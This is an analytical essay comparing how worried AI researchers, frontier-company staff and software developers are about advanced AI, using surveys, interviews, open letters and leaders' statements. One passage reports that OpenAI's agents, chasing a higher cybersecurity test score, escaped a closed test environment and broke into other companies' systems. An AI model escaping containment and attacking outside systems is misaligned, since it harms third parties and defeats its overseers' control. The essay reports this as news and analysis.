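This makes more sense if people judge separately how much AI will change the world and whether the change will be good than if worry is a single scale from relaxed to frightened. On a single scale, the group that named extinction more often should also have been keener to slow down. Someone who thinks AGI is coming expects a great deal of change, so they have more to hope for and more to fear. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll showed a similar pattern among people who expected human-level AI early.

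The UCL results show this only for groups, not individuals. About one in twenty of those who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk, and all of them could be among the people who oppose fast development. A 2022 survey of language-processing researchers provides better evidence that individuals combine hope and fear. IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes* reports that 23% of respondents agreed both that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war and that their field has a positive effect overall. That is about two-thirds of those who thought such a catastrophe was possible. Respondents who held one of these views were still somewhat less likely to hold the other.

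Doubts about how to reach AGI are a separate matter. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone can hold that view and still think AGI is inevitable if they expect somebody to invent a better approach. In the same survey, 77% gave priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. This result doesn't measure fear, since someone who considers AGI a distant fantasy would also choose the first option because the second seems a waste of money.

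### Theorists and scientists who apply AI

The UCL sample includes people who develop AI methods, scientists who apply AI to other fields and social scientists who study it. The first two groups roughly correspond to general AI researchers and application builders, but the paper doesn't compare their worries. O'Donovan and colleagues compared worries by gender, sector, belief in AGI, optimism and views of the public's knowledge. They cite Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough, the finding that committed users of a technology doubt it less than its makers do, but they don't compare makers and users of AI. The thirteen main findings listed for the project's full report, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), also include no comparison by field or type of work.

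The team could roughly separate people who apply AI from those who research it by using a question about how much each person's job involves AI, to which 75% answered "mostly" and 20% answered "somewhat". The second group probably contains many scientists for whom AI is one tool among several. It would leave out builders who work on AI products all day, but with about 850 people it is large enough to compare with the rest.

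### High hopes and high fears in one person

*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) comes closer. It reports a survey of 2,352 scientists in the United States who had published AI-related research. They took part in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the response rate was 8%. In 2025, Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published an analysis that also covered 2,352 AI scientists, apparently from the same survey.

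The scientists rated how likely AI was to have various effects, on a scale from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Bao used four benefits, such as better health and a stronger economy, and four risks: greater inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and job losses. None of the risks was extinction or a loss of control over AI. A statistical method then sorted people with similar patterns of answers into groups. The table compares the 2022 results with those of the 2025 analysis, as O'Donovan and colleagues report them:

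| Group | Perceived risks | Perceived benefits | 2022 analysis | 2025 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High | High | 41% | 40.9% |
| Positive | Low | High | 23% | 20.6% |
| Sceptical | High | Low | 21% | 9.5% |
| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 9% | 28.8% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 6% | 0.2% |

The largest group in both analyses expected high risks and high benefits. In the 2025 analysis, 21.2% of the American public did so. The other groups are less stable. The share of sceptics fell by more than half between the two analyses, probably because the method sorted the same answers differently, so any estimate of how many AI scientists are sceptical depends on which analysis is used.

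In the 2022 analysis, 64% of the scientists belonged to groups that expected high benefits and 62% to groups that expected high risks. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 40% of people would hold both, and 41% did. The scientists labeled "ambivalent" may therefore simply hold two separate opinions, rather than being torn between hope and fear. Bao's other calculations support this, since how risky a scientist considered AI accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how beneficial they considered it. Knowing that researchers are enthusiastic about AI therefore does little to predict whether they worry about these four risks.

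Bao also compared fields. Life scientists, including medical and agricultural researchers, are the closest match for application builders because most of them presumably use AI to study something else. After allowing for age, gender, politics, news habits and collaboration, they rated the risks 0.16 points lower than computer scientists did. The direction fits the claim about general AI researchers, but the difference is small on a seven-point scale. Life scientists also rated the benefits 0.14 points lower, so they seem to expect somewhat less of AI in general. Because the sample was large, Bao had planned to focus on results with a p-value below 0.01, and these two narrowly missed that threshold, at 0.011 and 0.012.

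The true difference between people who develop AI and people who apply it could be larger. Bao counted everyone who selected computer science as a computer scientist, even if they had also selected biology or medicine. A researcher who trains models to read X-rays might well select both computer science and medicine, which would put an application builder in the computer science group. Physical scientists and engineers, many of whom also apply AI, rated risks and benefits about the same as computer scientists.

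Scientists who had collaborated with more fields rated the risks slightly lower, by 0.06 points for each additional field. Bao had expected them to rate both risks and benefits higher, and suggests that working with other specialists may make people more confident that they can deal with the problems. Each extra point of attention to political news, on a five-point scale, went with a risk rating 0.19 points higher, more than the whole difference between life scientists and computer scientists.

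## Forecasts and warnings from staff of frontier AI companies

Staff at frontier AI companies build the most general AI systems, so if people who research general AI worry more than others, these staff should too. The surveys of published researchers probably underrepresent them. A panel of forecasters, a set of interviews and several public letters give more direct evidence, but only the panel and the interviews include other experts for comparison.

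### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, started a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, explain that public debates about AI rarely produce forecasts precise enough to turn out wrong. They recruited 339 experts in four groups:

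| Group | Members | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, most of them at top-20 institutions |
| Industry | 76 | 20 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors |
| Policy | 119 | Most work on AI policy at think tanks and similar organisations |

The first three waves covered topics such as electricity use, drug discovery and mathematics. The organisers compared every pair of groups on each forecast that clearly implied faster or slower AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a significant difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) concludes that the four groups largely predict similar futures, and reports no evidence that people's field of work explains their disagreements.

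They also describe 32 significant differences as similar to what chance would produce, but the number is a little higher than that. If the groups did not differ at all, about 20 comparisons would look significant, and 32 or more would do so only about 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent. They are not independent, because the same people answered many of the questions, so a count this high is more likely to occur by chance. The groups may therefore differ slightly, but a large and general gap between industry staff and academics is unlikely.

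These forecasts concern the speed of progress, which is a poor guide to how worried people are. The industry group also contains few people from frontier AI companies, and even the 20 in the table include staff of Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. If those 20 gave answers 20 percentage points higher than the other 56 people in the group, the group's average would rise by only about 5 points, so LEAP could miss a substantial difference between frontier staff and everybody else.

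Some heads of frontier AI companies expect advanced AI much sooner than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that something like AGI might be five to ten years away. In June 2026, the institute reported that the panel's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which explains part of the gap. The company heads might also know more than the panel, or they might be making forecasts that appeal to investors. The panel's later dates are not necessarily more sensible. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that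 recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

LEAP's organisers described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The figure is widely quoted, but they had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of 2030. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 20% for a scenario she considered impossible. The organisers corrected their report after a reader pointed out the problem.

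### Interviews about AI that improves AI

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, and compared the views of company and university researchers on whether AI would automate AI research and what would follow if it did. The extreme case is an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI system designs a better successor and the process no longer needs people.

Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at frontier AI companies and four had left them. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17 interviews, people feared that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six people worried that the first company or country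 to automate research would gain a lead that nobody could close.

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several thought automating research would require conceptual breakthroughs. Field and colleagues also report that people with little concern about the risks were mostly academics. This fits the claim that people who work on the most general systems worry more, perhaps because people have less cause to fear a development they think is far away.

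The numbers are too small to establish a difference between academics and company researchers. Only five of the 25 did not name automation as a top risk. Even if all five were academics, the other four academics would have named it, as would all seven company researchers. Chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time, and any other distribution of the five would be weaker evidence of a difference.

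The team invited 182 people for interviews, and 14% agreed. Seven interviewees came from a search for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", eight from conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. The academics had therefore probably thought about self-improving AI more than most of their colleagues. A sample of ordinary academics might have shown a larger gap between universities and companies.

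The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI, with their leaders' encouragement. One said that people in universities avoid the subject because they fear losing funding, and a doctoral student said that anybody who raises it risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher said that people inside a company watch AI improve and remember earlier objections that turned out to be false. Others mentioned a selection effect, because "deep believers" leave universities to join frontier companies. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, since they depend on investors.

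A professor from China described Chinese AI companies as "very application oriented" and said they just want to make money with AI and don't think about it taking over the world. A start-up founder thought many researchers worry mainly about superintelligence, while the companies themselves have to show investors growing revenue. Both were giving their impressions of other people's opinions, and the study had no group of application builders whose answers could confirm them.

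Company researchers also disagreed with each other. One rejected the "all or nothing view" in which somebody suddenly gets self-improvement working, and expected a gradual change that people could observe.

### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, staff of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people can understand or control. They add that society may need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

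The signatories do not ask anybody to slow down now. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstates the request. Anyone who read only that headline would think many of the signatories hold a much stronger opinion than they do.

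The list of signatories contained 1,134 people when a GitHub user copied it on launch day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of these, 533 worked for Anthropic, 330 for OpenAI, 191 for Google and 62 for Meta. Almost a quarter signed anonymously. By 2 August, the total had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

The first five signatories lead general AI research: the chief scientists of Thinking Machines, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and OpenAI's chief research officer. Further down the list are engineers who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a general model. Concern about automated AI research therefore extends beyond safety researchers, many of whom also signed.

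The list also includes at least two application builders, "forward deployed" engineers at OpenAI who typically adapt its models for particular customers. Other signatories work in sales or recruitment. Many give their title only as "Member of Technical Staff", which could cover general research, safety research or application building, and many give no title, so it is impossible to tell from the list which kind of work produces the most signatures. The companies could find out by matching the names to departments and comparing the share who signed in each.

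### Signatures and headcount

More than a thousand signatures sounds like a lot, but these companies are large. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reproduces a comparison that Andrew Trask made on the evening of the launch, using employee numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
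| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

About 4% of all these employees had signed. The figure for Google DeepMind is probably too high, because the signatures apparently include staff from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the employee count appears to cover only DeepMind. All three percentages rose in the following days.

Anthropic and OpenAI do much the same work, yet Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate, so the nature of the work cannot fully explain who signed. Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders had signed by launch day, which probably made it easier for their employees to sign. The organisers may also have known more people at Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, and points out that xAI is conspicuously missing, although it also builds general models.

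A person can be very worried and not sign the letter. The list grew by 190 names in the first five days, probably because people had not heard of the letter earlier or took time to decide, rather than because they became worried that week. Other employees may not have signed because they distrust the US government, fear for their careers or consider the request too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was not eligible to sign because he works for none of these companies, criticised the letter for playing down the danger. An employee who agreed with him might have refused to sign for that reason.

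A person can sign without being very worried. One engineer at Anthropic signed but said that the current pace of AI development was not "yet dangerous". A data scientist at Meta thought that good outcomes were most likely, but that the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. A senior research scientist at Google believed that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a carefully planned attempt to a hasty one in a crisis.

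Others were frightened. A member of OpenAI's pretraining staff felt "quite afraid of all paths" without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. An operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Only 70 of the launch-day signatories left a comment, so we cannot tell how common either attitude is among the rest.

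Mowshowitz concludes from the letter that many employees are "terrified" of what might happen next. Some clearly are, but the number of signatures cannot establish how many, because the letter's wording attracts people with different opinions. Mowshowitz himself praises it for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or thinking that the time to act has come.

### Why worried people keep building

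Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation of people who continue to develop a technology they fear to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. In this dilemma, two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each has a reason to race whatever it expects the other to do. A company that slows down alone loses customers and influence to its rival, and a company whose rival slows down gains by going faster.

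The signatories describe much the same pressure, so their continued work doesn't show that their worry is insincere. This argument is less convincing for an individual engineer than for a company, because one engineer who leaves barely changes the race. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the letter in July and later resigned from Anthropic. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive also signed the letter, which illustrates how much the signatories can disagree about what to do.

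### The letters of 2023 and 2024

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in California, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that Amodei, Hassabis and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed it along with hundreds of scientists and other experts. Because the statement mentions extinction and the 2026 letter does not, signing the statement is better evidence that somebody takes existential risk seriously. But it didn't commit signatories to any particular action, and someone who put the probability of extinction at 1% could sign as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

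In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for a "right to warn" about AI risks. They wanted protection from retaliation and said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. If they were right, public statements before then would have understated how worried company staff were. The 2026 letter was easier to sign because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so it may have drawn signatures from people who would not have signed a letter criticising their employer.

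### An accident that company staff saw from inside

The 2026 letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a closed test environment. According to Axios, the agents were trying to raise their score on a test of cybersecurity skills, and once online they broke into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. He also said the company might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities.

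OpenAI's staff could investigate their system's behaviour directly, while most other people relied on published accounts. Yet the incident also changed opinions outside the companies. Mowshowitz had thought it was too early to deliberately slow AI development, but afterwards he wrote that OpenAI might need to stop and solve severe alignment problems.

The incident cannot explain all the concern among company staff. Most of the people Field and colleagues interviewed had named automated AI research as a major risk almost a year earlier. Some signatories also described gradual changes at work. The head of pretraining at Anthropic wrote that the company's models were doing more of the work every month, including designing experiments, and that this had greatly sped up progress. He did not know where it would end and thought it wise to be able to slow down. An Anthropic researcher who wrote his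 own code a year earlier now gives instructions to Claude, the company's AI model, and lets it run the experiments.

### What company leaders said and did

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay that called on the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities until safety research could catch up. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, he argued for acting mainly because AI was speeding up its own development and because the July incident had shown that existing safeguards were inadequate. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, supported the call the same day. Amodei proposed three steps, the first of which was to give independent evaluators the same kind of access to a company's systems that its employees have.

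Company leaders went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He also wanted Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones, and to let the government halt the development of dangerous models. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence should exceed human abilities. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that they thought humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

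The leaders who give these strong warnings remain optimistic about AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei, the head of a frontier company, as calling a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits and partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland, an outside critic, wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. By this comparison, Amodei is less worried than Lifland, although Amodei sounds more worried than most people in business.

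### Warnings as advertising

Sceptics suspect that such warnings serve the companies that issue them. A chief executive who says his product may soon be too powerful to control is also telling customers and investors that it is extremely powerful. Quartz described an earlier essay by Amodei, from January 2026, as a threat assessment that also reads as "a positioning statement". Anthropic had a particular reason to care about its image in the autumn, because it was about to sell shares to the public. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, a record for a stock market listing.

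Slowing down can also be profitable, because companies that all agree to improve their products more slowly can spend less without losing customers to each other. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports on a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of such an agreement. China has also questioned American companies' motives. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), it fears a coordinated effort to stop it from catching up, and Amodei does support tighter restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China.

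The usual reply to the claim that these warnings are only publicity is that the companies have also made sacrifices, when they could have issued warnings and carried on as before. The law firm Holland & Knight recounts that after the July incident, OpenAI paused its reinforcement learning training, slowed other development and suspended work on Astra, its next model.

Any business whose product had just attacked other companies would have legal and commercial reasons to stop and investigate, whether or not its leaders feared for humanity. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of worry about the future, because no accident forced it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that the company acted "proactively", to improve both security and alignment. He adds that leading American companies are rarely more than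 a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose a large part of any lead in six weeks. He also announced the delay eleven days after the stock market listing, too late to raise the price of the shares that Anthropic had sold.

The delay was still a limited sacrifice, because Anthropic continued smaller research projects that would make up for some of the lost time. It also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this wait hopelessly short and compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 kilometres an hour instead of 90. The delay is consistent with a leader who is sincerely worried but thinks his company can manage the danger, or with one who wants better security for commercially valuable models and sees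 an opportunity to look responsible.

A wish to advertise explains the opinions of ordinary staff less well than those of their leaders. Field and colleagues promised their interviewees anonymity, so a company researcher who called automated research a danger gained no publicity. Coxon gave up his job. Staff can still be sincere and mistaken, especially if they mostly discuss the subject with colleagues who share their assumptions. Several of the people interviewed in 2025 said their colleagues tended to think as they did.

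## Surveys of people who build with AI

At least two application builders signed the letter of July 2026, but both worked for OpenAI, whereas most application builders work for firms that don't train general models. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, surveys tens of thousands of software developers every year about their tools, jobs and habits. No large developer survey appears to have included a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. There is therefore very little evidence about how much builders fear advanced AI, though there is plenty about what worries them at work.

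### Whom the developer surveys reach

About 49,000 people took part in Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), and 30,903 from 169 countries took part in its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). The 2026 survey ran from June to August, according to @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). Many people skipped questions, and only about 14,300 answered the one about trust in AI.

These are not random samples. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), anyone can take part, and Stack Overflow advertises the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who take all their questions to a chatbot have little reason to visit the site and are less likely to see the survey, so it may miss some of the heaviest users of AI. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said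 they visited less often for simple questions.

It is also unclear how many respondents are application builders. Someone who asks a chatbot to help write payroll software is a borderline case, because the finished product may contain no AI. The best match is probably the 3,758 people (about 8% of respondents) who in 2025 named the software they used to coordinate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers without names, so analysts could compare this group with the other respondents.

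### Trust in AI output

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of output from AI tools. About 33% of respondents trusted it. The share who distrusted it was 46%, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). Among those with more than ten years of experience, 21% highly distrusted the output, compared with 18% of those with five years or less.

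In 2026, the question was about trust in general, and the possible answers were different:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trusts AI output when it is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, but not for important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trusts it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Does not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |
| Trusts it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
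| Not sure, or does not use AI | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up four of these answers and reports that 87% had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year", but the two surveys offered different answers and don't support that comparison. The figure in the 2025 results is also 33%, not 31%. A developer who checks every line of AI-written code could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025 and "when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind. The 2026 answers are still more informative, because they show that most developers will use AI output they can check but few will rely on it for a decision that matters.

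### Accuracy, security, cost and jobs

The 2025 survey also asked people whether they agreed with several statements about AI agents, and 28,930 did so:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about the accuracy of agents' information | 57.1% | 29.8% | 86.9% |
| Concerned about the security and privacy of data | 56.1% | 25.3% | 81.4% |
| The cost of some agent platforms is a barrier | 25.4% | 27.9% | 53.3% |
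| Agents can be difficult to integrate with existing tools | 16.5% | 29.7% | 46.2% |

Only about 31% of respondents used agents at work at the time, so many of those who expressed these concerns did not. Their concerns may have come from chatbots, colleagues or the news.

Developers' most common frustration with AI tools, reported by 66%, was answers that are almost right. A program that fails immediately wastes a few seconds of a developer's time, but one that works in every test and then charges some customers twice can cost a firm a lot of money. In a 2026 survey of 28,945 developers by JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026).

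Tech Brew (2025) reports that 64% of developers said AI was not a threat to their jobs, down from 68% in 2024. The other 36% included people who weren't sure. For 2026, TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17% are concerned that AI may replace them. Some of the other 83% may have been undecided rather than unworried, and the wording of the question may have changed.

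The State of Devs survey, which 5,463 developers answered between July and September 2026, found more anxiety about work. *C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs* (2026), a French article about the results, reports that nearly half had experienced job insecurity. About 26% thought they would probably have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, which could include a recession or poor health as well as AI. Among those who rated their feelings towards AI, about half were positive and 39% were negative. By comparison, 62% of Stack Overflow's respondents in 2026 had a favourable attitude to using AI at work and 22% had an unfavourable one. The two surveys attract different people, so neither gives a safe estimate for developers as a whole.

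### Why these worries do not register in questions about extinction

A developer can be very worried about AI tools and still put the probability that AI causes human extinction at zero. Suppose an AI agent deletes her firm's customer records. She restores a backup, limits what the agent can do, and distrusts it from then on. She is worried about mistakes people can notice and undo, while questions about extinction concern much more capable systems whose mistakes might be irreversible.

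Distrust of today's tools could make someone more or less afraid of advanced AI. In 2025, about 40% of Stack Overflow's respondents said their AI tools were bad or very poor at complex tasks. One of them might reason that software this clumsy will never threaten humanity, and another that if developers can't get a small program to do exactly what they asked, they'll also fail with a system that runs a power grid. Both would tick "highly distrust", so a high level of distrust among builders can't be used to infer how they would answer the AI Impacts questions.

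Similar words can also refer to different dangers. JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that developers' fears about AI centre on "losing control". The phrase appears in a survey about coding, alongside concerns about code quality and professional competence, so it probably refers to control over one's own software. AI Impacts, by contrast, asks about a human failure to control AI that causes extinction or permanent disempowerment.

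The job question had a shorter time frame than the questions put to researchers. It was about respondents' current jobs, so a 60-year-old developer who expects AI to replace all programmers by 2040 could truthfully say her job is safe.

Stack Overflow came closest to the subject of advanced AI in 2025, when its survey asked in what situations people would still want another person's help if AI could do most coding tasks. Three-quarters chose "When I don't trust AI's answers", and 62% chose ethical or security concerns about code. Only 4% thought they would no longer need help from people. The question assumed that programmers would still decide whom to ask, so respondents who expect AI to escape human control could not express that view. The rest of the survey's AI section had no question about long-run risk either.

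Severin Field asked industry staff such questions, but only about 14 of them rated his statements, and some may have been general AI researchers. Stack Overflow could do much better by adding the broadest AI Impacts question to its next survey. Even if it showed the question to only 2,000 people, the margin of error for the share who answered 10% or more would be about two percentage points. The results would still depend on who chose to take part.

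### The Pew survey of AI experts

The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed people who work on AI in universities and companies. It drew up a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 or 2024. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 of them who lived in the United States and whose work or research related to AI completed the survey. Those criteria cover general AI researchers and application builders, but also people who study AI's effects on society.

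McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report that views differed by sector, particularly on corporate responsibility. Six in ten experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Experts in the private sector were less distrustful. This fits the idea that people in industry worry less, but company staff were in effect judging their own employers and colleagues. A professor might also distrust companies because of how they handle personal data, yet think extinction from AI is a fantasy.

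Male experts were much more optimistic than female experts. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, and 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned. The gap in expected effects was much smaller among the general public, where 22% of men and 12% of women expected a positive effect. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* describes the public survey, which included 5,410 adults.

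A comparison of general AI researchers with application builders therefore needs to account for gender. If 40% of one group and 20% of the other were women, the 27-point gap in optimism between men and women would make the groups' shares of optimists differ by more than five points, even if the kind of work had no effect.

### The argument that AI is a normal technology

If application builders are calmer about advanced AI than researchers, the best defence of their attitude is probably *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will change the world over decades and that people can remain in control throughout. They also class electricity and the internet, which both changed the world, as normal technologies.

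The argument separates invention, application and adoption. A laboratory invents a more capable model. Other people then have to turn it into products that work, and firms, hospitals and governments have to change their habits, rules and staff before those products make much difference. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to rebuild the factories around them. So even if models improve every few months, they can spread slowly through the economy, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

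Slow adoption matters for safety because it gives people time to find errors. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system would have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. If it took its instructions too literally or pursued the wrong goal, its users would notice while the damage was still small. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about accidents, misuse and growing inequality, and they want governments to make society more resilient to these harms. They consider a catastrophe caused by a misaligned superintelligence too speculative to base policy on.

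Application builders regularly run into the obstacles this argument describes. A builder may have a model that reads scans well and still wait a year for a hospital to approve it. People who train new models mostly see the invention stage, where progress is fastest. Both groups can be right about the part they see and still disagree about how soon AI will transform society.

Andrew Ng, who cofounded the Google Brain research team and now teaches AI and invests in start-ups, compared an AI model in a 2024 newsletter with an electric motor, which people can put in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He concluded that safety is a property of the application, so lawmakers should regulate applications rather than models. In a 2025 talk at Y Combinator, a company that funds start-ups, he called AGI overhyped and predicted that for a long time there would be many things people can do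 that AI can't.

Ng's comparison works well for misuse but less well for a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal, because some of that system's behaviour is a property of the model. Unlike a motor, such a system might try to escape while it is being tested.

### How quickly AI is spreading among developers

Software is a good place to look for evidence against slow adoption. In Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) puts the share at 83% for 2026, but Stack Overflow changed the question that year, so the increase from 2025 is less certain.

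Agents have spread even faster. In 2025, 14% of Stack Overflow's respondents used them at work every day. By April 2026 the figure was 37%, according to a separate, shorter survey reported in Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026). Senior executives and software architects used agents more than others, so having more of them in the second survey could explain part of the rise. But daily use also rose among developers alone, from about 15% to 40%. Only 28% of academic researchers used agents daily. Lack of contact with agents is therefore unlikely to explain why developers are calmer than academics.

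A short calculation shows what this does to the time available for correcting errors. Suppose the number of users doubles every *d* months, and people need *m* months to discover and fix a fault. Then:

users when the fault is fixed = users when it appeared × 2^(*m*/*d*)

If the two surveys were about ten months apart, daily use of agents among developers doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, a fault that took six months to fix would affect about 1.8 times as many people by the end, compared with about 4% more for a technology whose use doubles every ten years. This growth can't last long, since use can't exceed 100%, but for now developers have much less time to fix faults than the comparison with electric motors suggests.

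Narayanan and Kapoor responded to headlines about fast adoption by arguing that many people use AI but few use it much. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Their argument is less convincing for developers in 2026. At least 48% of Stack Overflow's respondents used AI every day (66% used coding assistants or agents, and 73% of those did so daily). Of the daily users, 31% spent at least four hours a day with AI, 24% two to four hours, and 26% one to two hours. Even if we count the lowest number of hours in each range and zero for everyone else, the average is nearly one hour per respondent per day, or about 12% of an eight-hour day.

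This is a much higher share of working time, but programmers are unusual because they understand computers, can often test an AI's work within seconds, and can undo most of their mistakes. Fast adoption in software is therefore weak evidence that courts or power stations will adopt AI as quickly.

Even within software, people are slower to give AI the riskiest work. About two-thirds of developers who use AI have it write code in areas they know well, while 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. In 2025, 76% had no plans to use it for deployment and monitoring in the next three to five years. Large organisations also seem more cautious. In the JetBrains survey, 37% of developers at large organisations said that more than four-fifths of their colleagues used AI, compared with 54% at small ones.

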